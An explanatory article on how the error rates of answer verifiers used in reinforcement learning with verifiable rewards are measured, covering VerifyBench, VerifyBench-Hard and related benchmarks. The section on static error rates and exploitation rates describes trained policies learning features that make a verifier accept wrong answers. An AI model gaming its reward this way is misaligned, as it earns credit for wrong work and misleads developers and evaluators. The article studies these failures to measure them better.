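# Benchmarks and audits of answer verifiers: how their error rates are measured

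## What answer verifiers do and how their errors are counted

An answer verifier is a program or language model that decides whether a response to a question is correct, usually by comparing it with a reference answer, which is the answer a dataset records as correct. Evaluators use verifiers to score a model's responses on a benchmark, and developers use them during training to turn each verdict into a reward. If a verifier rejects a correct answer, the benchmark score understates the model's ability, and training discourages a correct response. Accepting a wrong answer during training rewards the model for a mistake.

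Researchers measure how often verifiers make errors in several ways. Some collect responses, ask people to label them and compare the verifier's verdicts with the labels. Others write test answers whose correctness they know in advance, including answers meant to fool the verifier. Researchers can also take the rewards logged during a training run and judge the same responses again. Each method produces a percentage, but these percentages often aren't directly comparable because their denominators differ.

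### From response to reward

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, give an example from MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. A pirate searches seven islands, each with a one-in-five chance of holding treasure, and the problem is to find the probability that exactly four of them do. The reference answer is 448/15625, which is exactly 0.028672. The model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, applies the binomial formula and writes 0.028672 inside LaTeX's "boxed" command, the usual way to mark a final answer.

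A rule-based checker is a verifier made of hand-written rules. Given a response like this, it first extracts the answer from the surrounding text; the checker in Cai and colleagues' training runs takes the last boxed expression. It then normalises the answer, which may involve stripping spaces and dollar signs or parsing LaTeX into a mathematical object. Finally, it compares the result with the reference under some notion of equality and gives a verdict, which in training determines a reward of 1 or 0. In the treasure problem, a numerical comparison accepted the response, but an exact-match rule rejected it because it compared a decimal with a fraction, so a correct answer would have earned 0.

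*Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) points out that each stage is a design decision with its own way of failing. Math-Verify, a widely used open-source library from Hugging Face, involves many such decisions. According to the copy of its documentation on the software index Ecosyste.ms, the library searches a response with a ranked list of text patterns, from the most concrete answer format to the most abstract. If a pattern matches several times, the library tries the last match first. It keeps the first match that converts into an expression in SymPy, a computer-algebra package, and only then compares it with the reference answer.

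A verifier's verdict can even depend on whether a library is installed. The documentation for TorchRL, PyTorch's reinforcement learning toolkit, describes a reward function that compares answers symbolically if Math-Verify is installed and otherwise strips whitespace and compares strings. If the reference answer is 1/2, a response of 0.5 would presumably score 1 with Math-Verify and 0 without it.

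This kind of training is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, traces the term to the training recipe of the language model Tülu 3 and the method's popularity to DeepSeek-R1. The model being trained, called the policy, writes a group of responses to the same question, and the verifier gives each one a reward of 1 or 0. A common algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), then subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If the verifier accepts two of eight responses, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each accepted response gets a weight of about +1.73 and each rejected one about −0.58. The update makes the accepted responses more likely and the rejected ones less likely. Because the calculation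 uses only the verifier's verdicts, a wrong response that the verifier accepts also gets +1.73.

### Language models as verifiers

A model-based verifier is a language model that checks answers. Some developers prompt a general model to judge the response, while others fine-tune a model for the task. A generative verifier writes out reasoning before its verdict. A discriminative verifier outputs the verdict directly, which takes less computation. Neither kind needs a separate rule for every way of writing a number.

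Language-model verifiers also make errors. In another of Cai and colleagues' examples, the problem was to find the sum 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … + 99 − 100, which is −50. The model answering it miscopied the question and then produced a long run of empty boxes. The rule-based checker rejected this response, but the language-model verifier gave it full marks. The same verifier rejected the correct decimal in the treasure problem, so the flexibility that language models are supposed to offer did not help there.

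A verifier can also return no verdict because it crashes, runs out of time or cannot parse the input. Xin counts these cases separately and defines coverage as the share of inputs on which the verifier returns a verdict. Without that figure, a broken verifier can appear accurate. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, replayed 80 faulty tool calls (structured requests that a model sends to other software) through jsonschema, an open-source validator. The validator accepted none of them, which gave it a false positive rate of zero. But it had failed to parse all 80, so that rate does not measure how well it detects faulty calls.

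### Verdict against truth

When a verifier gives a verdict, it either accepts or rejects the response, and the response is either correct or wrong, so there are four possible outcomes. The numbers below are for a hypothetical verifier that accepts 5% of wrong responses and rejects 10% of correct ones, on 1,000 responses of which 100 are correct.

| | Correct response | Wrong response |
|---|---|---|
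| Verifier accepts | true positive: 90 | false positive: 45 |
| Verifier rejects | false negative: 10 | true negative: 855 |

All the usual rates are calculated from these four cells, and they differ mainly in their denominators. The next table gives each formula and its value for the same verifier when 10% of the responses are correct and when 80% are. At 80%, the counts are 720 true positives, 80 false negatives, 10 false positives and 190 true negatives.

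| Rate | Formula | 10% correct | 80% correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate (FPR) | false positives ÷ all wrong responses | 5% | 5% |
| False negative rate (FNR) | false negatives ÷ all correct responses | 10% | 10% |
| Recall | 1 − FNR | 90% | 90% |
| Youden index (J) | 1 − FPR − FNR | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Precision | true positives ÷ all accepted responses | 66.7% | 98.6% |
| False omission rate | false negatives ÷ all rejected responses | 1.2% | 29.6% |

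The false positive and false negative rates start from the truth and ask what the verifier did. The Youden index combines them: it is the probability that the verifier accepts a correct response minus the probability that it accepts a wrong one. At J = 0 the verdict carries no information about correctness, and below zero a rejection is the better sign. (Some theoretical work uses J to predict how fast a policy learns.)

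Precision and the false omission rate start from the verdict and ask about the truth, and these depend on the share of correct responses. Writing π for that share:

precision = π(1 − FNR) ÷ (π(1 − FNR) + (1 − π)FPR)

When π is 10%, there are nine wrong responses for every correct one, so a third of the responses the verifier accepts are wrong even though it accepts only a small fraction of the wrong ones. When π is 80%, there are few wrong responses to accept by mistake, and precision reaches 98.6%. The false omission rate, which is the share of rejected responses that are correct, rises from about 1 in 86 to nearly 3 in 10. In RLVR, π varies with the difficulty of the questions and normally rises as the policy improves, so a verifier's precision can climb during training even if the verifier doesn't change.

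*Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) includes a verifier whose rejections were nearly always right, but which accepted most wrong responses. The verifier is a language model that checks its own answers to OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad-level problems. It rejected only 9–13% of the wrong responses, a false positive rate of 87–91%. The public tests that came with a set of programming tasks rejected 82–91% of the wrong programs, a false positive rate of 9–18%.

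Re-judging only the rejected responses in a training log gives a false omission rate. Estimating the FPR and FNR requires samples of both the accepted and the rejected responses.

### Dividing by everything

Cai and colleagues also report totals for MATH-500, again for responses from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Their rule-based checker produced 52 false negatives and no false positives. Their language-model verifier produced 81 false negatives and 168 false positives. They divide each count by all 500 items, which gives 10.4% false negatives and 0% false positives for the checker, and 16.2% and 33.6% for the language model. They accurately call these "marginal rates", but earlier in the paper they use the standard definitions, in which the false positive rate is a share of wrong responses and the false negative rate is a share of correct responses. The two sets of numbers are easy to confuse. Gupta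 and Joshi's survey repeats 10.4%, 16.2% and 33.6% without the denominator, a few pages after giving the standard definitions.

Calculating the standard rates requires the number of correct responses, which does not appear beside the counts. From the counts, there must be between 168 and 419 wrong responses and between 81 and 332 correct ones. The language model's false positive rate was therefore at least 168/419, or 40%, and could have been much higher. Its false negative rate was at least 81/332, or 24%. The rule-based checker's false negative rate was at least 52/332, or 16%, assuming that both verifiers judged the same responses, as they did in the two examples that Cai and colleagues print.

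Cai and colleagues give the untrained model's accuracy on MATH-500 as 52.0%, so it is reasonable to guess that half the responses were correct. On that guess, the rule-based checker has a false negative rate of 20.8%, and the language model has a false positive rate of 67.2% and a false negative rate of 32.4%. The language model's Youden index (J) is then 0.004, which means it accepted correct and wrong responses about equally often and its verdicts were close to worthless. Someone who mistook the marginal rates for standard ones would calculate a J of 0.50 and conclude that the verifier was mediocre but usable.

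A rate of 38% from the work on TinyV, a small model-based verifier, has been mislabeled in a similar way. Cai and colleagues' text correctly reports that over 38% of the responses rejected by a rule-based system were correct, which is a false omission rate. But the caption of their opening figure presents 38% as the rate of false negatives, and Xin cites it as a false negative rate. For the invented verifier above, when 80% of responses were correct, the false omission rate was 29.6% and the false negative rate was 10%.

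### When a test finds no errors

Suppose a team runs a verifier on 300 wrong responses and it accepts none of them. The measured false positive rate is 0%, but a verifier with a true rate of 1% would still accept none of them about one time in twenty, because 0.99 to the 300th power is 0.049. The usual 95% upper limit on the true rate is therefore nearly 1%. The rule of three approximates this limit as 3/n when n trials produce no errors. To lower the limit to 0.1%, the team would need about 3,000 wrong responses with no errors.

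Xin reports a Wilson score interval for each measured rate. Because this interval is two-sided, its upper limit is slightly higher than the one given by the rule of three. In one category of rewritten answers, the checkers rejected none of 573 correct variants. The Wilson interval for that rate runs from 0 to 0.7%, while the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.5%. Ray reports the counts alongside the rates, so readers can calculate the limits themselves. For example, a checker built on SymPy accepted none of 60 wrong answers, but 60 cases are too few to rule out a rate of nearly 5%.

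Even a 1% false positive rate adds up during training. Cai and colleagues train with batches of 128 questions and eight responses to each, or 1,024 responses per step. If half of them are wrong, a verifier with that error rate rewards about five wrong responses at every step.

The 3/n limit also assumes independent trials, but verifier errors tend to cluster because an awkward question or odd format can cause an error every time it appears. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which checker failures had an intraclass correlation of 0.53 across eight responses to the same question, though they add that the question's difficulty may explain part of it. If wrong acceptances clustered to that degree, 300 responses at eight per question would be about as informative as 64 independent ones, and the upper limit after a test with no wrong acceptances would be close to 5% instead of 1%.

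Increasing the sample size does not reveal how a verifier handles kinds of response that the test left out. Ray notes that a rate of zero for the stricter verifiers applies only to the cases that the study generated.

### Who decides what is correct

Calculating any of the rates above requires a true label for each response, which many benchmarks get from human annotators. Annotators can recognise an equivalent answer in an unfamiliar form, but they are slow and expensive, and they disagree on hard material.

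Researchers who publish human labels therefore usually report how well the annotators agreed. Raw agreement is a poor measure when most responses are of one kind. Suppose two annotators each mark 90 of 100 responses as correct, and give the same label to 90 of the 100. If they had handed out their labels at random in those proportions, they would still have agreed on 82% of the responses (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

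κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Here κ is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ 0.18, or 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. If each annotator had marked half the responses as correct, the same 90% agreement would give a κ of 0.80. Like precision, κ depends on the mix of correct and incorrect responses, so comparing κ values from two datasets requires some care.

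Annotators can agree closely and still mislabel responses, because they may both trust a wrong reference answer. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, were wrong. Such errors limit how accurately anyone can measure a verifier's error rate. If 2% of the responses labelled wrong are actually correct, a perfect verifier will accept them and show a false positive rate of 2%.

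A stronger or more specialised language model can supply the labels at much lower cost, but it makes errors of its own. Cai and colleagues use TinyV to re-judge answers that a rule-based checker has rejected. By their calibration, it recognises 93% of the correct answers in that pool and wrongly passes 3% of the wrong ones. That 3% matters a good deal when few of the rejected answers are correct. If only 2% were correct, TinyV would flag about 4.8% as correct, more than twice the true share. If the calibration holds, subtracting 0.03 from the flagged share and dividing the result by 0.93 − 0.03 removes the bias. The paper's appendix on MATH-500 does not name the source of its true labels. Math-Verify's verdict matches the label in both printed examples, so Math-Verify may well have supplied the labels, in which case the counts include its errors too.

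The remaining option is to construct the answers so that nobody has to judge them. Xin starts from a reference answer and makes a change that cannot alter its mathematical meaning, such as adding a full stop at the end. If a verifier rejects the result, that is a false negative. Changes that do alter the meaning, such as adding one to a number, test for false positives in the same way. Because no annotator is needed, the tests can be very large (Xin's has 307,420 verdicts). However, the designer chooses the mix of cases, and Xin acknowledges that real models do not produce the variants at equal rates. The percentages therefore describe how a verifier treats certain forms of answer, not how often it errs on a model's actual output.

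### Static error rates and exploitation rates

Most of the rates so far are static error rates, meaning researchers measured them on a fixed set of responses that did not come from training against the verifier. Gupta and Joshi find that almost all the published rates in their survey rest on fixed sets of outputs. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), a study of faulty test suites for code, also distinguishes measuring the suites, as an earlier audit had done, from measuring what happens when models train against them.

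The exploitation rate is the share of accepted responses that are wrong after the policy has trained against the verifier. It equals one minus precision on the trained policy's output, so it isn't directly comparable to a static false positive rate, which is the share of wrong responses that the verifier accepts. The hypothetical verifier had a false positive rate of 5%, but with 10% of responses correct, a third of the responses it accepted were wrong before any training.

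A change in the responses can add to this difference. An exploitable false positive is a wrong acceptance that depends on a feature of the response that the policy can learn to produce, such as an opening phrase. If one in a thousand wrong responses in a fixed test set has the feature, it barely affects the static rate. If the policy learned to include the feature every time, the verifier's false positive rate on its responses would be much higher.

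The training reward alone may not reveal the change, since the log records both correct and incorrect acceptances as 1. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows mathematically that the observations available during RLVR are in general insufficient to detect accepted errors. To measure an exploitation rate, researchers therefore need to record an oracle reward alongside the training reward, using a more trusted judge's verdicts on the same responses.

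## VerifyBench: judging model answers against human labels

The most direct way to find out how often a verifier errs is to give it responses that people have already marked. Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *VerifyBench*, built two test sets for this purpose, VerifyBench and VerifyBench-Hard. Each item contains a question, a reference answer, a model's response and a human label that records whether the response is correct. The verifier sees everything except the label and gives a verdict. Its score is its accuracy, the share of verdicts that match the labels. (A cross-domain benchmark from a different team is also called *VerifyBench*.)

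An answer verifier usually has to judge each response on its own against a reference answer. Most earlier benchmarks for reward models test a different task. RewardBench, for example, pairs a better response with a worse one, so a judge can do well by ranking the two. *VerifyBench* gives this gap in its abstract as the reason for building the benchmark.

### How the standard set was built

Yan and colleagues collected questions and reference answers from 41 sources and sorted the answers into four types: numbers, mathematical expressions, multiple-choice options and text. They then had 22 language models, some open and some proprietary, answer the questions. The variety helps because models differ in how they lay out a solution and state the final answer. A test built from one model's responses might only measure how well a verifier judges that model's responses.

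Llama-3.3-70B, a language model from Meta, then gave each response a provisional label. Two annotators labelled each response, and an arbiter settled their disagreements. Finally, Yan and colleagues cut the pool to 2,000 responses, half of them correct and half wrong.

The annotators could see Llama's provisional labels while they worked on this set. That probably saved a lot of time, but it makes their agreement weaker evidence that a label is correct, since both may have followed the same wrong suggestion. Any mistakes left in the labels would also tend to be Llama's, and a judge that made the same mistakes would be marked correct.

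### Scores by type of answer

The rule-based library Math-Verify scores 66.95% on the standard set but only 51.6% on text answers. If the four answer types are equally common, it averages about 72% on the other three. The highest score Yan and colleagues report is 95.85%, from gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that they prompted to act as a judge.

A verifier that rejected every response in this set would score 50%, and so, on average, would one that tossed a coin. This makes 51.6% a very poor result. When half the responses are correct, accuracy converts directly into the Youden index:

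J = 2 × accuracy − 1

Math-Verify's J is 0.34 on the whole set and 0.03 on text answers, assuming that these are also half correct and half wrong. For gpt-oss-120b, J is 0.92.

The conversion gives the sum of the two error rates but doesn't separate them. For Math-Verify, a reasonable guess is that nearly all the errors are false negatives, since Gupta and Joshi report that rule-based checkers reach a precision of at least 0.99 on mathematics. If it accepted no wrong responses, it would have recognised about 34% of the correct responses overall and about 3% of the correct text answers. The library works by turning answers into SymPy expressions, so it isn't suited to text answers such as the name of a person or a chemical compound. A developer who used it to train a model on questions with text answers would reward almost no responses, even correct ones.

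There is no similar shortcut for gpt-oss-120b, because its accuracy only shows that its false positive and false negative rates add up to 8.3%. A judge that accepts 8.3% of wrong responses and never rejects a correct one would score 95.85%. So would a judge that rejects 8.3% of correct responses and never accepts a wrong one, but the two would have very different effects on training. In a training step with 1,024 responses, half of them wrong, the first judge would reward about 42 wrong responses and the second would reward none. On difficult questions, where only 10% of responses are correct, the first judge's precision would fall to 57%, while the second's would still be 100%.

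### Choosing items on which models disagree

The standard set is also too easy to distinguish strong judges from one another. A judge with 95% accuracy makes 100 errors on 2,000 items, and its score has a 95% margin of error of about one point either way. If most good judges score within a few points of each other, the benchmark can't rank them reliably.

For VerifyBench-Hard, Yan and colleagues had five models judge responses and looked for those on which the models split three to two. Human annotators then labelled these responses, this time without seeing a model's label. The resulting set has 1,000 responses, 709 wrong and 291 correct.

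This is an efficient way to find difficult items. If five judges each erred independently on 5% of responses, only about 2% of responses would split them three to two, so a random sample would be almost all easy cases. However, the method can only find mistakes that some of the judges avoid. A wrong response that fools four or all five models never enters the set. Such shared mistakes may be common. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the errors of nine frontier judges were so correlated that together they carried about as much information as two independent votes. A high score on VerifyBench-Hard therefore does not show how often a judge makes the mistakes that other judges also make.

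It also means that the percentages can't be used to estimate a judge's error rate in ordinary use. They measure its performance on a small set of contested responses, and the size of that set depends on which five models were used to select it.

The excess of wrong responses in VerifyBench-Hard could mean that the judges were more prone to accept a wrong response than to reject a correct one. Gupta and Joshi mention another study with the same pattern, in which verifiers disagreed mostly about incorrect responses. But the excess also depends on how many wrong responses were in the original pool, so it is only weak evidence that the judges lean towards accepting.

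### A verifier that rejects everything

A program that rejects every response scores 70.9% on VerifyBench-Hard, higher than several large models in Yan and colleagues' results.

Those models can still be more useful than the program that rejects everything, despite their lower accuracy. That program has a Youden index (J) of 0, and if it supplied the rewards in GRPO, every response in a group would get 0 and the policy would learn nothing. A judge that errs on 30% of the wrong responses and 30% of the correct ones would have slightly lower accuracy, at 70%, but its J would be 0.4 and a policy could learn something from its verdicts. The comparison is a reason to distrust accuracy on a set with this mix of labels.

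Judges with the same score can have different false positive and false negative rates. For each score on VerifyBench-Hard, the table gives the error rate and J in the two extreme cases, where the judge's errors are all false positives or all false negatives. The 87.9% score is from gpt-oss-120b. The paper's results table includes this score, but its discussion still gives 72.4% as the best on this set, which may be left over from an earlier version.

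| Score on VerifyBench-Hard | Errors in 1,000 | If all are false positives | If all are false negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 87.9% | 121 | FPR 17.1%, J = 0.83 | FNR 41.6%, J = 0.58 |
| 72.4% | 276 | FPR 38.9%, J = 0.61 | FNR 94.8%, J = 0.05 |

A judge that scores 72.4% might be fairly informative, or it might be rejecting nearly every response. Even gpt-oss-120b, which clearly beats the 70.9% baseline, might be rejecting two in five correct responses. Reporting the four counts behind each score, or just the two error rates, would resolve this ambiguity.

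### Judges scored on items they helped to choose

Some of the models that Yan and colleagues scored on VerifyBench-Hard had also helped choose its items, which puts them at a disadvantage. Two or three of the five judges accepted each wrong response in the set, and two or three rejected each correct one. Averaged over the five judges, the verdicts used for selection must therefore have false positive and false negative rates between 40% and 60%, and a J between −0.2 and 0.2, whatever the human labels are.

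Any of the five models that gives roughly the same verdicts when run again will repeat the errors that got the items into the set. A model that wasn't involved doesn't have this disadvantage, because the items weren't chosen for being ones it gets wrong. One of the five could still have been right much more often than the others, and their scores could improve if the researchers ran them again with a different prompt.

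This complicates comparisons between older and newer judges. Gupta and Joshi summarise the results as a loss of about 20 points on the hard items for general language models and about 8 for the best systems. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, about three months after the first version of the paper appeared, so it is unlikely to have been one of the five models used to select the items. Its lead over the older models probably reflects a real improvement, but some of the gap may come from how the items were chosen. A fairer comparison would leave out those five models, or use new items chosen with a different panel to test whether the ranking changes.

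Selecting responses on which judges disagree also makes label errors matter more. Judges disagree on responses that are difficult to classify, such as a correct answer that is less precise than the reference, and people find many of these difficult too. If 3% of the labels on VerifyBench-Hard were wrong, up to 30 of the 121 errors attributed to gpt-oss-120b could be label errors. In at least one of the judge errors that Yan and colleagues print, the human label appears to be wrong and the judge right to treat two answers as equivalent. One example isn't enough to estimate how often the labels are wrong, but it is a reason for some caution about small differences between the top judges.

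### Newer judges, with and without the reference

Most of the judges in the original results date from 2024 and 2025. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested several newer judges on 316 items sampled from VerifyBench-Hard. The items form one part of LongJudgeBench, a collection of tasks in which judges assess long texts. The responses average about 3,050 tokens (words or parts of words), with a median of about 1,700.

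Chen and colleagues ran each judge at temperature 0, which minimises randomness in its output. They tested every judge with only the question and the response, and again with the reference answer. In a third condition, they added a rubric, a written list of judging criteria.

| Judge | No reference | Reference | Reference and rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 59.8% | 89.2% | 81.3% |
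| Kimi-K2.6 | 57.9% | 84.8% | 82.0% |
| Qwen3-Max | 53.2% | 82.9% | 81.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 70.9% | 82.3% | 81.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 61.7% | 82.3% | 75.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 79.7% | 79.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, without thinking | 49.7% | 78.8% | 78.2% |
| Qwen3-32B, with thinking | 45.9% | 73.4% | 68.0% |

With the reference, DeepSeek-V4-Flash has the highest score, but the margin of error on 316 items is about 3.4 points either way, too wide to show that it is better than gpt-oss-120b, which scored 87.9% on the full set. The prompts may differ too. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, scores 79.7% here, well above the 72.4% that Yan and colleagues describe in their text as the best result on the full set, so the sample or the prompt may have made the task easier. The scores do show that a newer or more capable general model isn't necessarily a better verifier. GPT-5.2 is less than three points ahead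 of GPT-4o-mini, and Qwen3-32B did worse when it reasoned at length before answering.

Chen and colleagues don't say how many of the 316 responses are correct. If they drew the items at random from VerifyBench-Hard, between 67% and 75% of the responses should be wrong, and a judge that rejected every response would get that same score. Most of the judges beat that comfortably when they have the reference, but Qwen3-32B with thinking might not.

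Without the reference, seven of the eight rows fall below that range. GPT-5.2's score of 70.9% is what a program that rejected everything would be expected to get. The judges were not rejecting everything, or they would have scored about the same. If 70.9% of the sampled responses are wrong, GPT-4o-mini could only have scored 40.2% by failing to reject at least 43% of them. Chen and colleagues count a missing judgement as an error, which could explain a few of these cases, but most are probably wrong responses that the judge accepted. Accuracy indicates something about the direction of error here only because it is so low.

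Yan and colleagues had also run judges on the standard set without reference answers, and accuracy fell. This is most likely because a judge with the reference has to find the final answer in the response and decide whether the two are equivalent, while a judge without it has to work out whether the answer is right, which can be as difficult as solving the problem. That probably explains why GPT-5.2 gained only 11 points from the reference and GPT-4o-mini gained nearly 40, since a stronger model can solve more of the problems itself. With the reference, a judge's score depends less on how well it solves problems and more on how carefully it compares answers.

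Adding the rubric to the reference lowered the score in every row of the table, by 0.3 to 7.9 points. Chen and colleagues don't isolate the cause on these items, but a list of criteria may draw the judge's attention to the quality of the explanation, even though the label depends only on the final answer. When they sorted the items by response length and tested four of the stronger judges without a reference, accuracy generally fell from the shortest quarter to the longest.

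### Training against judges of different accuracy

Yan and colleagues tested whether verifiers that score better on the benchmark produce better policies in RLVR. They trained a policy with GRPO under each of five verifiers and compared the learning curves. According to Gupta and Joshi, the judges with an accuracy of 81% or less made the policy worse than it was before training, and those with 92% or more improved it.

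Those two numbers are Gupta and Joshi's reading of Yan and colleagues' training curves alongside the judges' benchmark scores. Yan and colleagues do not state either cut-off in the text. On that reading, none of the five judges scored between 81% and 92%, so training could start to help anywhere in that gap, and neither number should be treated as a threshold. With only five judges, it is also difficult to separate the effect of accuracy from that of their other differences, such as size or tendency to accept answers.

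The harm at 81% is harder to explain than the improvement at 92%. If 81% is a score on the balanced standard set, it corresponds to a J of 0.62. The theory that Gupta and Joshi review predicts that, if the errors are random, a policy keeps learning as long as J is above zero, though more slowly. Since the policy ended up worse than it started, the judge's errors may have followed a pattern that the policy could learn to exploit, or the judge may have been much less accurate on the policy's responses than on the benchmark's. The benchmark score can't distinguish between these explanations, because Yan and colleagues' labels cover responses collected in advance from 22 other models. Human labels on samples of the policy's own responses, taken at several points in each run, could distinguish between them.

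Other results in the survey also suggest that a more accurate verifier does not necessarily train a much better policy. xVerify, a model trained to check answers, was far more accurate than Math-Verify at classifying responses, but using it as the reward improved the resulting policy by only 0.8 points. In another case, fine-tuning improved a verifier's performance on labelled responses, but the policy then learned to exploit it.

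## Human-labelled tests in science and advanced mathematics

Many scientific answers have several accepted forms. For example, "NaCl" and "sodium chloride" name the same substance. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) collected such questions for the other benchmark named *VerifyBench*. It has 3,989 questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology, at the level of university courses and academic competitions.

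Two annotators labelled each response, and an independent reviewer checked their labels. A pair of annotators then cross-checked 800 of the items, 200 from each subject. Under the guidelines, annotators had to accept both common and systematic names for chemicals, and to mark a response as wrong if it derived the correct result but then stated a different final answer.

The annotators' agreement was 0.88 to 0.92, but the paper's main text doesn't name the statistic. If it is raw agreement, Cohen's kappa would be about 0.76 to 0.84. If it is kappa, the annotators gave different labels to about 4–6% of responses. Either way, a difference of a point or two between verifiers is smaller than the disagreement between annotators.

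All the responses come from QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team. They average 4,553 tokens and often include reconsidered steps and abandoned attempts. Because the set uses only one answering model, compared with 22 in Yan and colleagues' set, it can't measure how well a verifier judges other models' responses. Most of the general models that Li and colleagues tested as judges are also Qwen models, or versions of them trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. These judges may make some of the same errors as QwQ-32B and so be more likely to accept its wrong answers.

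### Extracted answers and full responses

Li and colleagues tested verifiers in four settings, which combined two kinds of input with two output limits. The verifier always received the question and the reference answer, along with either the full response or only the answer that QwQ-32B had put in its final box. Its output was limited either to 8 tokens, which leaves room for little more than a verdict, or to about 4,000, which lets a generative verifier reason first.

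A verifier can make errors whether it is given only the boxed answer or the full response. A boxed answer may lack a unit or definition given earlier in the response, while a full response contains many intermediate results, any of which might match the reference. With short outputs, xVerify-9B-C, one of a family of fine-tuned verifiers, was slightly more accurate on full responses (90.96%) than on boxed answers (89.07%). With long outputs, R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B, a smaller verifier that reasons before giving its verdict, had a recall of 93.98% on boxed answers and 86.36% on full responses, so it rejected more than twice as many correct responses when given the full response.

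Giving the verifier only the final answer also requires a program that can extract it. Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026), in *BERT-as-a-Judge*, measured how often extraction fails for 36 models on 15 tasks. They told each model to end with "Final answer:" followed by its answer, extracted the answer with pattern-matching rules, and compared the resulting scores with labels from a judge model. Human annotators agreed with 97.5% of the judge model's labels in a sample of 3,212 annotations. On open-form mathematics, the rules understated the accuracy of Llama-3 70B by 30.4 points, of which 29.0 came from answers they could not extract. On multiple-choice questions, they understated the accuracy of Qwen-3 32B by 23.8 points, but nearly all of that came from the comparison after extraction. A single error rate for the checker would combine extraction failures with comparison errors,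 which need different fixes.

The output limit mainly affected verifiers that reason before giving a verdict. When limited to 8 tokens, the Qwen3 models, the DeepSeek-R1-Distill models and two of the fine-tuned verifiers returned no valid verdicts. xVerify, which gives its verdict directly, was almost equally accurate under either limit.

The Qwen2.5 models also answer directly, yet their recall on full responses appears to vary greatly with the output limit. For the 7B model, it is 93.74% with short outputs and 75.90% with long ones. The difference is probably a reporting error. In physics, the model's accuracy is 86.66% under both limits, while its recall drops from 98.17% to 86.64%. For both to be true, the model would have to reject about 100 more correct responses and exactly as many more wrong ones. The recall figures for two of the xVerify models also seem to have been swapped between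 the results tables. Li and colleagues conclude that general models gain substantially from longer outputs, but this is clear only for the models that cannot answer in 8 tokens.

### Error rates behind the accuracy scores

A verifier's accuracy and recall are enough to calculate its false positive rate if the number of correct responses is known. Li and colleagues say that 45% of the responses in the whole benchmark are correct, but their results don't fit that figure. Almost every biology accuracy corresponds to a whole number of items out of 249, and the overall scores match the subject scores only if biology contributes about 249 items and the other subjects about 1,000 each. The recall figures similarly imply that 1,693 of about 3,240 scored responses (52%) were correct, with the share ranging from 34% in chemistry to 88% in physics.

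The next table gives error rates for full responses and long outputs, estimated from these reconstructed totals. Items on which a verifier returned no verdict probably count as errors.

| Verifier | Type | Accuracy | FNR | FPR (estimated) | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xVerify-8B-I | fine-tuned | 90.1% | 14.5% | 5% | 0.81 |
| R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B | fine-tuned | 81.9% | 13.6% | 23% | 0.63 |
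| general-verifier | fine-tuned | 79.0% | 7.0% | 36% | 0.57 |
| Qwen3-14B | general | 91.1% | 6.3% | 12% | 0.82 |
| Qwen3-32B | general | 84.7% | 9.7% | 21% | 0.69 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | general | 81.9% | 6.5% | 31% | 0.63 |

Li and colleagues conclude that specialised verifiers are more accurate but reject more correct answers, while general models are more inclusive. This describes xVerify well, but the other two fine-tuned verifiers were less accurate than most of the general models. One of them, general-verifier, accepted over a third of the wrong responses. Every model received xVerify's prompt, which may have put the others at a disadvantage. Even so, Qwen3-14B was slightly more accurate overall than the best xVerify model in this setting (91.11% against 90.86%).

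xVerify's strictness is most costly in mathematics, where xVerify-8B-I rejected 44% of the correct responses and accepted about 4% of the wrong ones. In physics, QwQ-32B was usually right, so a program that accepted every response would score about 88%. Qwen2.5-7B scored 87%.

### A third label for invalid responses

*CompassVerifier* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) labels each item as correct, incorrect or invalid. Its benchmark, VerifierBench, has roughly two correct responses for every three incorrect ones, and about 7% of its items are invalid. The invalid items include responses that break off, repeat themselves or refuse to answer, as well as questions that are ambiguous or have a wrong reference answer.

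The third label keeps faulty items from distorting a model's measured ability, but it combines cases that developers would want to treat differently. A response that repeats itself until it reaches the length limit deserves no reward, but if the reference answer is wrong, the response may be correct and the developer should remove or repair the question. The label also makes it an error on VerifierBench to call a truncated response incorrect, although doing so makes no difference to a training reward of 1 or 0.

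Liu and colleagues started with over 1.3 million responses from more than 50 models to questions from 15 datasets. They had Qwen2.5 models of three sizes judge each response, and discarded those with unanimous verdicts as too easy. DeepSeek-V3 then judged the remaining responses several times with different prompts. Those on which its verdicts agreed became training data, and human annotators labelled the others. Most of the test set comes from the human-labelled responses. As with VerifyBench-Hard, the selection removes mistakes that all the judges share, and here the first three judges belong to one model family.

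The annotators also wrote down their reasons, which Liu and colleagues used to identify over 30 types of verifier error. One is accepting an equivalent but unsimplified expression when the question asks for a simplified one. Another is requiring every answer listed in the reference when any one of them would be correct. To avoid either error, the verifier has to take the question into account as well as compare the two answers.

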